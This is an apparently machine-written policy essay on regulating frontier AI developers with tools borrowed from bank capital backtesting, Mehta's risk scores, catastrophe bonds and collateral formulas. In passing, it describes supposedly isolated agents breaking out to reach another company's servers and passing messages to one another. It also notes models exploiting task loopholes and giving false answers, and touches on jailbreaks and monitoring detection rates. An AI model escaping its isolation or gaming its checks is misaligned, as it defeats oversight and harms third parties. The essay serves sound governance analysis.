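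Outside auditors raise the chance of discovery. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire one every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but it is unclear whether it must check the incident count. The Act attaches the audit to its section on safety frameworks, not to the one on incident reports, although the Illinois General Assembly elsewhere describes audits as if they covered both.

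Employees can reveal incidents that the documents leave out. Illinois will forbid retaliation against staff who handle critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the Act or a substantial danger to the public, and California already has similar protection. These protections are weaker for small incidents, because a developer that conceals an event that falls short of the legal definition hasn't broken the reporting rule, and the event may not be a substantial danger by itself. A broader definition would therefore also strengthen whistleblower protection.

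Victims can provide another check by disclosing incidents themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and all three states let members of the public report incidents.

### Better monitoring makes the record look worse

The state reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. Poor monitoring therefore gives a developer a legal defence against heavy fines for concealment, as well as reducing the number of incidents it reports.

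Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 real incidents in one quarter and 80 in the next, with the same amount of use. Its monitoring detects 30 per cent of them in the first quarter. The developer then improves it to detect 60 per cent:

First quarter: 100 × 0.30 = 30 recorded incidents

Second quarter: 80 × 0.60 = 48 recorded incidents

The developer has become 20 per cent safer, but its recorded rate has risen by 60 per cent, so a simple rule would cut its compute.

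The developer could avoid this by running the new monitor over its stored logs from the first quarter. The monitor would find about 60 incidents, and the fall from 60 to 48 matches the real improvement. OpenAI did something similar after the breach when it reviewed an old training run with a better monitor. A rule could require this comparison after every change to the monitoring and adjust the threshold to match. It could also bar compute cuts for old minor incidents that the developer finds and reports this way. Serious incidents would still need a response, since the danger may remain.

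Auditors could estimate the detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 60 of 100, then 48 recorded incidents suggest about 80 real ones. A regulator could then base the developer's compute on the corrected figure, so that developers would no longer gain compute by monitoring poorly. The correction is reliable only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. In early 2026, few auditors would have thought to plant a fault in which hundreds of supposedly isolated agents pass messages to one another.

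## Bank capital rules and a proposed version for AI developers

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is money from its shareholders that can absorb losses. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much they need, and a model that understates the risk saves them money. Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have therefore counted each model's errors and demanded more capital when there are too many. They have also published the probability that this count will lead them to misjudge a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts six parts of bank regulation to frontier AI, but not the count of model errors.

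### Counting a model's mistakes

Every trading day, the bank's model forecasts a loss, called value-at-risk, that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. If the forecast is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the standard, and each country puts it into its own rules. The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, sorts banks into three zones by their exceptions over the past 250 days. (The amber zone was yellow in the original.)

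| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Increase over the green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | None |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 13% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 17% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 22% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 25% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 28% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% |

The bank multiplies a measure of its potential trading losses, averaged over 60 days, by the number in the table. If the measure is $1 billion, the bank needs roughly $1.5 billion of capital in the green zone and $2 billion in the red. The measure is expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes under conditions taken from a year of severe stress. The bank's own modelling produces both this measure and the separate daily forecast, so a fault that causes exceptions probably distorts the capital figure too.

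Banks count exceptions once using actual losses and again using the losses they would have made if they had kept the previous evening's positions all day. The second count is there because profitable trading during the day could hide a bad forecast. The larger count applies. A day also counts as an exception if the bank is missing either the forecast or the result. Under the AI incident laws in California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, a developer whose monitoring fails has nothing to report.

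An exception means that a bank lost more than it forecast, however large or small the loss. A bank that forecasts large losses and then incurs them has no exceptions, but it must hold more capital because of the forecast. Overstating risk therefore raises a bank's capital requirement directly, while understating it leads to exceptions. AI developers currently face no such trade-off because nobody requires them to forecast their incidents.

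The multiplier alone is too small to deter a serious understatement. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal bell curve and its model understates every loss by half. The bank would have about 30 exceptions a year, well into the red zone, but would still hold a third less capital than it should:

0.5 × (2.00 / 1.50) = 0.67

The supervisor can forbid the bank to use its model, which is the stronger deterrent. The Committee also applies this penalty to individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must calculate its capital with the standard formula, which normally gives a bank less room to choose its own assumptions.

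### False alarms and missed faults

An accurate model can have a bad year by chance. If each day has probability p of an exception, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. These add up to 89.2 per cent, leaving a 10.8 per cent chance of five or more, so about one accurate model in nine would fall in the amber or red zone in a given year.

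Now suppose the model has twice the stated exception rate, so p is 0.02. The chances of zero to four exceptions are then 0.6, 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 per cent, so the faulty model has a 43.9 per cent chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets out both kinds of error for every possible threshold. The table shows four of those thresholds.

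| Exceptions needed before the supervisor acts | False alarm: accurate model | Missed fault: twice the stated rate | Missed fault: three times the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Each step down the table reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. No single threshold keeps both low, so the Committee uses three zones. Amber begins at five exceptions because an accurate model would have five or fewer at least 95 per cent of the time. The threshold for red is set the same way, using 99.99 per cent. An amber result could come from an accurate model or an inaccurate one, so the supervisor should look for more information.

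Missed faults in a bank's model matter more than the small differences in percentages suggest. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) gives the example of a model whose loss forecasts cover 97 per cent of days instead of 99. If results follow a bell curve, an accurate model's forecast losses would be nearly 25 per cent larger.

More data would reduce both false alarms and missed faults. Over 1,000 days, an accurate model would average ten exceptions, and one with twice the stated exception rate would average 20. A threshold of 15 would wrongly flag the accurate model about 8 per cent of the time and miss the faulty one about 10 per cent of the time. But the supervisor would have to wait four years for the data, and an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times by then, much as Waymo does with its driving software.

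False alarms also accumulate, so over five separate years a bank with an accurate model has about a 43 per cent chance of at least one year with five or more exceptions (1 − 0.892^5). A supervisor that cut a developer's compute after every such year would regularly punish careful developers.

The 1996 framework deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. A bank with five to nine exceptions generally has to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. The Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". The bank has to explain every exception, and the supervisor treats some explanations as worse than others. The capital increase should apply if the bank's systems recorded a position wrongly, but it may not if markets moved in a way that almost no model would have predicted.

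The FAA, by contrast, bears the burden of proof before it restricts an airline. The Basel approach suits AI better, because the developer holds most of the evidence and would have a reason to produce it. The Committee wanted an automatic increase for ten or more exceptions, with relief only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in how markets behave.

### What supervisors did in 2020

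Those circumstances arrived in March 2020, when markets crashed at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine systemically important US banks, whose failure could endanger the financial system, averaged 6.3 exceptions each in the first quarter. US rules still used the older multipliers, which rise from 3 to 4, also an increase of one third. Without intervention, the exceptions would have raised banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion.

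US regulators prevented this. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), certain banks could keep their 31 December 2019 multiplier until 30 September 2020. Regulators later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March.

They had two reasons. The first was that the models were probably not to blame. Abboud and colleagues ran several standard models on a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model had six exceptions that quarter and the worst had eleven, so the banks did about as well as the best model, with far more complicated holdings. The comparison slightly favours the banks, because they tend to forecast larger losses than necessary, as Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, and that caution may have kept their exceptions down.

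The other reason was that the rule demands more capital just when banks have lost some. A bank short of capital may trade less, which makes markets even more volatile and can cause further exceptions. Economists call a rule with this effect procyclical.

European supervisors reached the same result by other means. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) let banks offset the increase in capital required for exceptions by reducing another requirement by the same amount. In its example, a bank goes from four exceptions to ten, which raises one requirement from 1,000 to 1,333. The other falls from 400 to 67, so the total stays at 1,400. The euro area's central bank, the ECB (2020), offset the rise in the multiplier based on exceptions by lowering a second multiplier that supervisors set by judgement.

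The PRA ended its arrangement on 30 September 2020. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) explains that after that date, a bank had to apply to exclude exceptions that its model had not caused. This was slower than general relief, which protected both banks with faulty models and banks caught in a crash, but it was better because it separated the two.

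An AI regulator would face the same pressure if many developers had incidents at once, for example if a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) worked on every major model. Each developer could plausibly claim bad luck. But the case for relief would be weaker than it was for the banks. Demanding capital in a crash can deepen the crash, whereas restricting a vulnerable model normally reduces the harm, as long as the developer is still allowed to repair it.

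### Mehta's four measures

Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, covers the models that developers run for their own research, testing and production. These are often a developer's most capable models, but most regulation applies only once a model reaches customers. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was one of these internal models.

The proposal includes a system for developers, outside testers and government evaluators to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of losing control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists who already have a response plan. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could assess them. Neither agency has the legal power to require reports, so the system would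 start as a voluntary pilot.

The other part sets safety buffers, which in Mehta's scheme are extra testing, audits and restrictions instead of capital. Three scores for each model determine how large they are. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. The Basel rules similarly give riskier assets more weight in calculating a bank's capital.

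The second score, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), measures how much time experts have spent trying to make the model fail:

CRTH = the sum of (hours × independence × access) for each group of testers

Independence has a maximum of 1, for testers with no ties to the developer. Access is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can send it prompts at a high rate and 0.2 for those with ordinary access. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders. The buffers increase when the total is low because more uncertainty remains, though a low total doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

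The third is the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), which ranges from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools when testers attack it or change its circumstances. Mehta gives no formula for combining these results. If the score is an average, it could hide a few severe failures, which is the weakness Zabolotnii found in weighted scores.

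A fourth measure, the Capability Surge Index (CSI), applies to the whole industry. It combines the growth rate of the most important developers' total ECAR with the results of dangerous-capability tests and the rate of improvement on standard agent benchmarks. Buffers would grow when capabilities surge and shrink when progress slows. This design is modeled on Basel's counter-cyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom so that they have it in the bust. It avoids the problem of March 2020 because the requirement rises before the trouble starts.

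The analogy is weaker when the buffers are lowered. After a bust, banks have usually written off their bad loans, but a slowdown in AI progress leaves existing models as dangerous as before. ECAR would keep some buffers in place because it depends on each model's level, not on the industry's growth. Mehta also argues that rules which visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government.

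Most of these measures cover a trailing period of weeks to a few quarters, so a developer gains less by improving its scores just before an assessment. Because trailing measures can miss a sudden jump, Mehta adds triggers that tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance.

### The worked example

Mehta applies the three scores to a hypothetical Model X, an agent that about 400 researchers use inside a major developer. It has many tools and persistent memory. It can't deploy code by itself, but it writes to a system that feeds other products, which increases its reach.

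Each factor has a best estimate and a range:

| Factor | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| C, training compute | 3 × 10^26 operations | None, since the developer disclosed it |
| A, autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| R, reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

Best estimate: 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

Upper estimate: 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

Mehta uses the upper estimate so that a developer who reveals less gets a higher score. This puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. Mehta attributes the result to the developer's incomplete disclosure of the tools the agent can use. But even with full disclosure of the tools, Model X would have stayed just inside the tier, because fixing autonomy at 0.70 and leaving reach at its upper value gives a score of 5.25 × 10^25. The developer would also have to narrow the estimate of reach, and narrowing reach alone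 would be enough if it settled at 0.15.

The hours of testing come from three groups:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 hours short. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably during long tasks.

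These results lead to four restrictions. Model X may write only to approved destinations on the network. It loses its connection to the system that feeds other products until an independent audit. The developer may not give it more users or tools. Model X must also undergo an independent evaluation, which adds testing hours, before anyone reassesses its tier.

Mehta doesn't give a formula for turning the three scores into these four restrictions. None of the restrictions reduces the compute available to the developer. A regulator could add a compute limit, but the example doesn't show how to set it.

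### How automatic it is, and which inputs count errors

Mehta proposes a partly automatic system in which an official controls the counter-cyclical part. The tiers and the immediate triggers could work automatically. The coordinator must respond publicly to the Capability Surge Index but has the final say over how large the buffers are, which Mehta calls "guided discretion". The index is meant to make the coordinator explain its decision, "not to automate the decision". In the abstract, Mehta writes less cautiously that faster growth in capability "automatically triggers stronger safeguards".

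Hardly any of the inputs are errors:

| Input | What it measures | Does it count errors? |
|---|---|---|
| C | Compute used in training | No |
| A and R | An assessor's estimate of autonomy and reach | No |
| CRTH | The amount and quality of testing | No, only the effort spent looking for them |
| ARS | Behaviour under attack and in new conditions | Yes, but only in tests |
| CSI | Growth in ECAR, plus capability tests and benchmarks | No |

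Developers would publish their incident counts, and the coordinator would watch for the same jailbreak succeeding at two or more developers. But the incident counts would not affect the three scores, so two developers that trained identical models and deployed and tested them in the same way would get the same scores even if one had far more real incidents.

Basel's count of exceptions could fill this gap. A developer might forecast a rate of serious safety alerts per 1,000 agent-hours that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100, and a regulator could count the days when the actual rate was higher. High forecasts would need to carry a penalty, since a developer could otherwise avoid exceptions by forecasting a very high rate. The penalty could be tighter limits on what the agents may access, much as a bank with a higher forecast must hold more capital. The regulator would still need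 to check the developer's monitoring.

### Gaming the scores

Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness. Banks have long chosen favourable assumptions for their own models, and Basel now sets a floor on the risk-weighted assets they calculate, at 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. If the standard figure is $100 billion and a bank's own is $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

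For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, so that any trained assessor would get the same score. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the factors. Serious misreporting would carry penalties. Mehta also argues that a developer cannot reduce its buffers by testing less, because a low CRTH increases them.

That last defence guards against too little testing but not against low-quality testing. The developer of Model X could make up its 412 missing hours with about 1,375 more hours from its own team. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help, though someone would have to decide what counts as repetition. Requiring a minimum number of hours from independent testers would be simpler.

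A floor copied from Basel would also be too low for Model X. If the standard method gave 6.4 × 10^25, the floor would be 72.5 per cent of that, or 4.6 × 10^25, and the developer's own score could fall below the strictest tier. Making the standard score the minimum would prevent this.

A developer could also honestly lower the score of a model that remains dangerous. Because ECAR multiplies its factors, a powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Mehta anticipates the general problem, setting a small minimum for R above a certain level of capability and requiring a new score whenever the reach changes. But a minimum of 0.01 would give Model X an upper estimate of about 2.6 × 10^24, one twentieth of the strictest tier's threshold. The minimum would have to reflect how far the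 model could get if the isolation failed.

Measuring against the frontier can also loosen the rules for a model that hasn't changed, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a rival releases an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, and assessors halve Model X's autonomy score as a result. Model X's upper estimate falls to 3.2 × 10^25, and it leaves the strictest tier. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for industry-wide rules, but it would also partly hide an industry-wide rise in autonomy. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous together, their relative scores would stay the same and the combined ECAR wouldn't rise. Only the capability tests and benchmarks in the index would show the change. Fixed scales, revised on announced dates, would be safer.

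### Capture and abuse by the state

A few rich companies would have strong reasons to influence the coordinator. They could lobby it, hire its staff and help write its rules. To counter this, Mehta proposes making officials wait before they join a developer, disclosing their private meetings, including outside groups in rule-making and employing enough technical experts to check developers' claims.

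These are reasonable precautions, but other parts of the proposal make capture more rewarding. The coordinator has discretion over the size of the buffers, and Mehta wants developers to help set the thresholds so that they see them as legitimate. Developers may therefore be able to get a threshold changed even if they can't change their scores. Publishing the reasons for each decision would at least let outsiders see when that happens.

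Mehta warns that a government coordinating the system could use safety reports to monitor what developers can do, pressure them to help intelligence services, demand hidden access to their models or punish companies it dislikes. A later, hostile government could also make a voluntary system compulsory.

Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, and would leave model weights and user data out of them. Developers and civil-society groups would have seats on an oversight board, courts could review major decisions, and the system would expire unless legislators renewed it. Mehta accepts that these measures reduce the danger without removing it, and that any central coordinator carries the same risk. Collecting as little information as possible to protect developers from the state also conflicts with the scoring rule, which raises a developer's score when it discloses too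 little. The legal limits would therefore have to specify which facts a developer must provide.

### False precision

Mehta reports no experiments. Every threshold in the example is illustrative, and changing one assumption can reverse a result. Model X's total of 588 weighted hours depends mostly on the independence weight chosen for the developer's own testers. If that weight were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and Model X would pass.

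Mehta also acknowledges that the scores are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance. Mehta replies that the proposal adopts the purpose of bank rules but not their exact form, and that a pilot should test and correct the scores before anyone relies on them. Meanwhile, wide ranges produce larger buffers, so uncertainty at least counts against the developer.

The planned exercises would simulate events such as a stolen model or a sabotaged training run, then measure how quickly people respond and how long the breach lasts. They could show whether the reporting system works, but not whether a model with twice the ECAR does twice the damage. A bank learns every day whether its loss forecast was right, and even with 250 days of results, a supervisor misses many faulty forecasting models. ECAR is harder to check because it estimates the damage from events that everyone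 hopes never happen. For now, it is more useful for deciding which models to examine first than for setting exact limits.

### No lender of last resort

If a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can lend it money while it recovers or while regulators close it in an orderly way. Mehta points out that no institution could do the equivalent once a misaligned model has spread. AI developers also lack the kind of market that continuously reprices banks' risk.

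Mehta answers that this makes prevention more important, and that the missing backstop limits the comparison with banks. The proposal also requires plans for shutting down dangerous models, based on the plans that large banks prepare for their own failure. Such a plan could stop the copies a developer controls, but not stolen copies.

Another difference is that Mehta's buffers consist of precautions, while a bank's capital buffer is money that can still cover losses after every precaution has failed. If Mehta's buffers fail, the people harmed have no funds to claim from unless the developer has also set money aside.

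## Collateral and catastrophe bonds for AI developers

Collateral is money or other assets that a company sets aside to cover harm it may cause. It matters most when the damage is more than the company could pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina $125 billion, and argues that no AI company could pay for a disaster on that scale. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so they have little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that.

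The money could come from the developer, but existing proposals mostly rely on investors and rival developers. Under these proposals, an incident may change what a developer pays or what victims receive, but it doesn't change how much compute the developer may use.

### Investors' money as collateral

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money, usually in safe assets that it can sell quickly, and the insurer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If the disaster described in the contract happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose that amount. If it doesn't happen before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. KBRA, a credit-rating agency, puts the market at more than $61 billion.

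A catastrophe bond holds a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover, so victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent. This also makes the cover expensive, because an ordinary insurer can use the same capital to back many policies that are unlikely to produce claims at the same time. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

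AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue catastrophe bonds themselves. The difficulty is deciding which event should trigger payment. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, the payment should match the harm, but victims could wait years. If it pays after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, the money would arrive sooner but might not match the harm. The bond could also pay once AI losses across the industry reach a set total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was at fault, but a careful developer's bond would be as likely to pay as a careless one's.

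The Hugging Face breach shows that a measurable event could trigger a payout even when the damage is small. A trigger based on agents breaking into another company's servers would have released money in July 2026. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when the event occurs, then having a court decide whether the developer is liable. This would keep the money from being spent elsewhere, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

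### A surcharge for poor safety

Under the AI Frontiers proposal, each developer's coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would set the surcharge by scoring the developer's safety practices and controls, much as a credit rating affects what a company pays to borrow. Nobody has built the index yet, though AI Frontiers argues that organisations such as METR already produce some of the evaluations it would need.

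AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent of the collateral a year, and adds four to six times that because investors would be so uncertain:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%

2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

Ordinary catastrophe bonds pay about 6.5 per cent above the US Treasury rate, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026). If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral.

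The proposal has no rule for converting a score into a surcharge. If the best score earned the 10 per cent rate and the worst the 14 per cent rate, a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by moving from worst to best. AI Frontiers itself estimates that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the saving would be a weak incentive unless the bonds became much larger.

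AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful that the price would reveal the risk, because developers know far more than investors and somebody would still have to pay for a costly assessment. Investors might also refuse to buy the bonds because an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares too, so they would lose on both. AI Frontiers expects some investors to protect themselves by betting against those shares.

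### Triggers that developers write themselves

A related design, the AI risk bond, addresses unpredictable behaviour in current models, such as exploiting loopholes in a task or repeatedly giving false answers. Each developer writes its own trigger, auditors rate its risk management, and investors decide what return they want. Supporters argue that a regulator's list of triggers would soon be out of date.

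The return a catastrophe bond must pay depends on how likely investors think a loss is. If an investor can earn 4 per cent safely and sees a 2 per cent chance of losing everything on the bond, the bond must pay about 6.1 per cent to match the safe return on average (1.04 / 0.98 ≈ 1.061). At a 5 per cent chance of loss, it must pay about 9.5 per cent. Cautious investors would want more. Disclosure that persuaded investors the worst outcomes were less likely could therefore save a developer money, even if its model stayed the same.

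Investors lose money when a bond's trigger is met, so they would probably accept a lower return if the trigger is narrow, although supporters expect them to demand a higher one. A developer could then sell a cheap bond that almost never pays out. Potential victims want a broad trigger but have no part in the sale, so a regulator would have to set a minimum breadth on their behalf.

### Making rivals pay

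Friedman would make the rest of the industry responsible for whatever a failed developer couldn't pay. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, calculated from inputs such as its compute, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. US deposit insurance similarly charges banks according to financial and risk measures.

In a hypothetical example, a developer causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $40 billion. Three rivals with riskiness scores of 3, 2 and 1 cover the remaining $60 billion, paying $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion respectively. This arrangement would give developers a strong reason to watch one another and share safety tools. However, the suggested inputs to the riskiness score mostly measure size, so a developer that halved its incident rate would owe the same amount unless the formula also included incidents.

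American nuclear power has a working version of this arrangement. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover for a reactor accident, with about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from the industry collectively and the rest from the government. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* urges Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI. An AI disaster could be harder for the industry to cover, since it might reduce the value of every AI company just as those companies had to pay.

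A developer might also take more risks if it expected rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer exhaust its own funds first. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or leave the company's assets with less scrupulous owners, so he also considers letting rivals pay earlier, as a loan to the developer.

All of this depends on courts holding developers liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had taken reasonable care, but it doesn't require them to hold collateral or insurance. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed a bill that would shield developers from liability for mass casualties. A developer with such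 protection would have much less reason to buy cover.

| Scheme | What changes the price | What causes a payment | Effect on permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers' catastrophe bond | Safety practices, and incidents only if they affect the score | A disaster that meets the trigger | None, unless a regulator makes cover a licence condition |
| AI risk bond | Investors' view of the risk, which an incident could change | An event the developer has defined | None |
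| Shared residual liability | The riskiness formula changes each company's share | Damage beyond what the responsible developer can pay | None |

### A collateral formula that limits compute

The following formula is an invented illustration and comes from none of these proposals. It turns the developer's error record into a limit on compute:

permitted compute = posted collateral / (charge per unit × error multiplier)

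Suppose a developer posts $3 billion in collateral and the charge is $20 million per 1,000 accelerators. The multiplier on that charge rises from 1.5 to 2.0 as errors accumulate, the same range as in the Basel rules for banks.

$3,000 million / ($20 million × 1.5) = 100, or 100,000 accelerators

$3,000 million / ($20 million × 2.0) = 75, or 75,000 accelerators

A developer with the worse record loses a quarter of its compute, provided the regulator can control its chips or cloud access. *Impossible Cloud Network* (2025) describes a related rule for a decentralised cloud service. Hardware suppliers must lock up digital tokens in proportion to the hardware they supply before it can run, and they lose some of the tokens if it fails. In the formula above, errors raise the collateral requirement even if nobody makes a claim.

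### Buying back the compute

The developer could keep all 100,000 accelerators by posting another $1 billion instead of fixing its errors. It would still own the money unless there was a claim, so its only cost would be the extra return it could have earned elsewhere. If that were 6 percentage points a year, the cost would be $60 million a year. Trout and colleagues report that technology companies are on course to spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so the richest could easily afford it.

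Smaller developers might not be able to post collateral. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain services that promise to process transactions, warns that collateral requirements can leave a service in the hands of a few wealthy providers.

A regulator could cap compute so that developers could not escape the restrictions by posting more collateral. A developer with a multiplier of 2.0, for example, might be limited to 75,000 accelerators however much it posted. The cap would then be the main limit on compute, and the collateral would mainly serve to compensate victims.

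Investors are unlikely to supply collateral on this scale soon. At AI Frontiers' prices, $3 billion of collateral would cost $300 million to $420 million a year. AI Frontiers' upper estimate for the whole initial market is $500 million, which would support fewer than 17,000 accelerators at a multiplier of 1.5. Investors would bear the loss after a disaster, so the developer would need to put up some of its own money to have a strong reason to be careful.

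### Choosing the charge

The charge of $20 million has to come from somewhere. One approach is to set it equal to the expected yearly loss. If 100,000 accelerators had a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $2 billion, or $20 million per 1,000 accelerators. But nobody knows the chance:

| Yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster | Charge per 1,000 accelerators | Permitted accelerators at a multiplier of 1.5 |
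|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 million | 1,000,000 |
| 2% | $20 million | 100,000 |
| 20% | $200 million | 10,000 |

Existing data can't show which row is right. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, found no published loss history for the AI insurance products they examined. Public incident databases are growing by 29.7 to 62.2 per cent a year, but the insurance economist Martin Eling warns against treating those figures as estimates of loss (Homeland Security News Wire, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*). Some of the growth comes from wider use of AI and better reporting.

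A regulator that set a fixed compute limit would face the same uncertainty, but the formula at least makes the assumption visible. The regulator could start with a high charge and lower it as evidence improved. The result would still be a policy choice rather than a measurement, because a tenfold error in a guess about a rare disaster produces a tenfold error in the compute allowed.

### Sudden demands for money

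Suppose the incident that raises the multiplier to 2.0 also leads to a $600 million claim. The remaining $2.4 billion supports only 60,000 accelerators. To keep 100,000, the developer must find $1.6 billion just when investors are least willing to lend. If it can't, it has to switch off 40,000 accelerators. The developer would be tempted to cut safety research and monitoring, which bring in no revenue, and might then miss its next errors.

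Using shares in AI companies as collateral could make this worse, because their value would probably fall after the same incident. *SoK* describes a similar danger when one pool of collateral secures several blockchain services, since a single fault can cause losses in all of them.

The regulator could avoid most of these problems by accepting only cash or government debt that the developer hasn't pledged elsewhere as collateral, allowing 30 days to replace it, and exempting monitoring and essential safety work from the cut. It would have to check that the developer didn't relabel ordinary work as safety work. It would also need a separate power to stop dangerous work immediately, so that an ongoing attack couldn't continue during the 30 days.

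### Disasters that money can't repair

The $3 billion would cover 2.4 per cent of the damage from another Hurricane Katrina and less than 0.02 per cent of the cost of another Covid-19 pandemic. It could not bring back the dead, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability for harm is inadequate for governing frontier AI and that regulators must act before harm occurs.

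The formula acts before a disaster if small errors raise the multiplier early enough. A regulator could also take collateral after a near miss, in proportion to the harm that might have happened. If an incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, the developer would lose $100 million. Trout and colleagues note that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours punitive damages on this principle, though other scholars would restrict such damages to make liability easier to insure. But somebody would again have to estimate the chance of disaster. And if a disaster came without warning signs, the multiplier would stay at 1.5 until it was too late. For such a risk, a direct limit on the dangerous work is better than any amount of collateral.

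### The market by December 2026

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have issued a catastrophe bond for harm caused by its AI, and no government appears to have required one. In June, Leung and colleagues attributed this to the lack of an accepted, measurable trigger. A provider could have an outage or withdraw a model without a matching rise in insured losses. Leung and colleagues expect simpler arrangements, such as groups of companies insuring one another, to come first.

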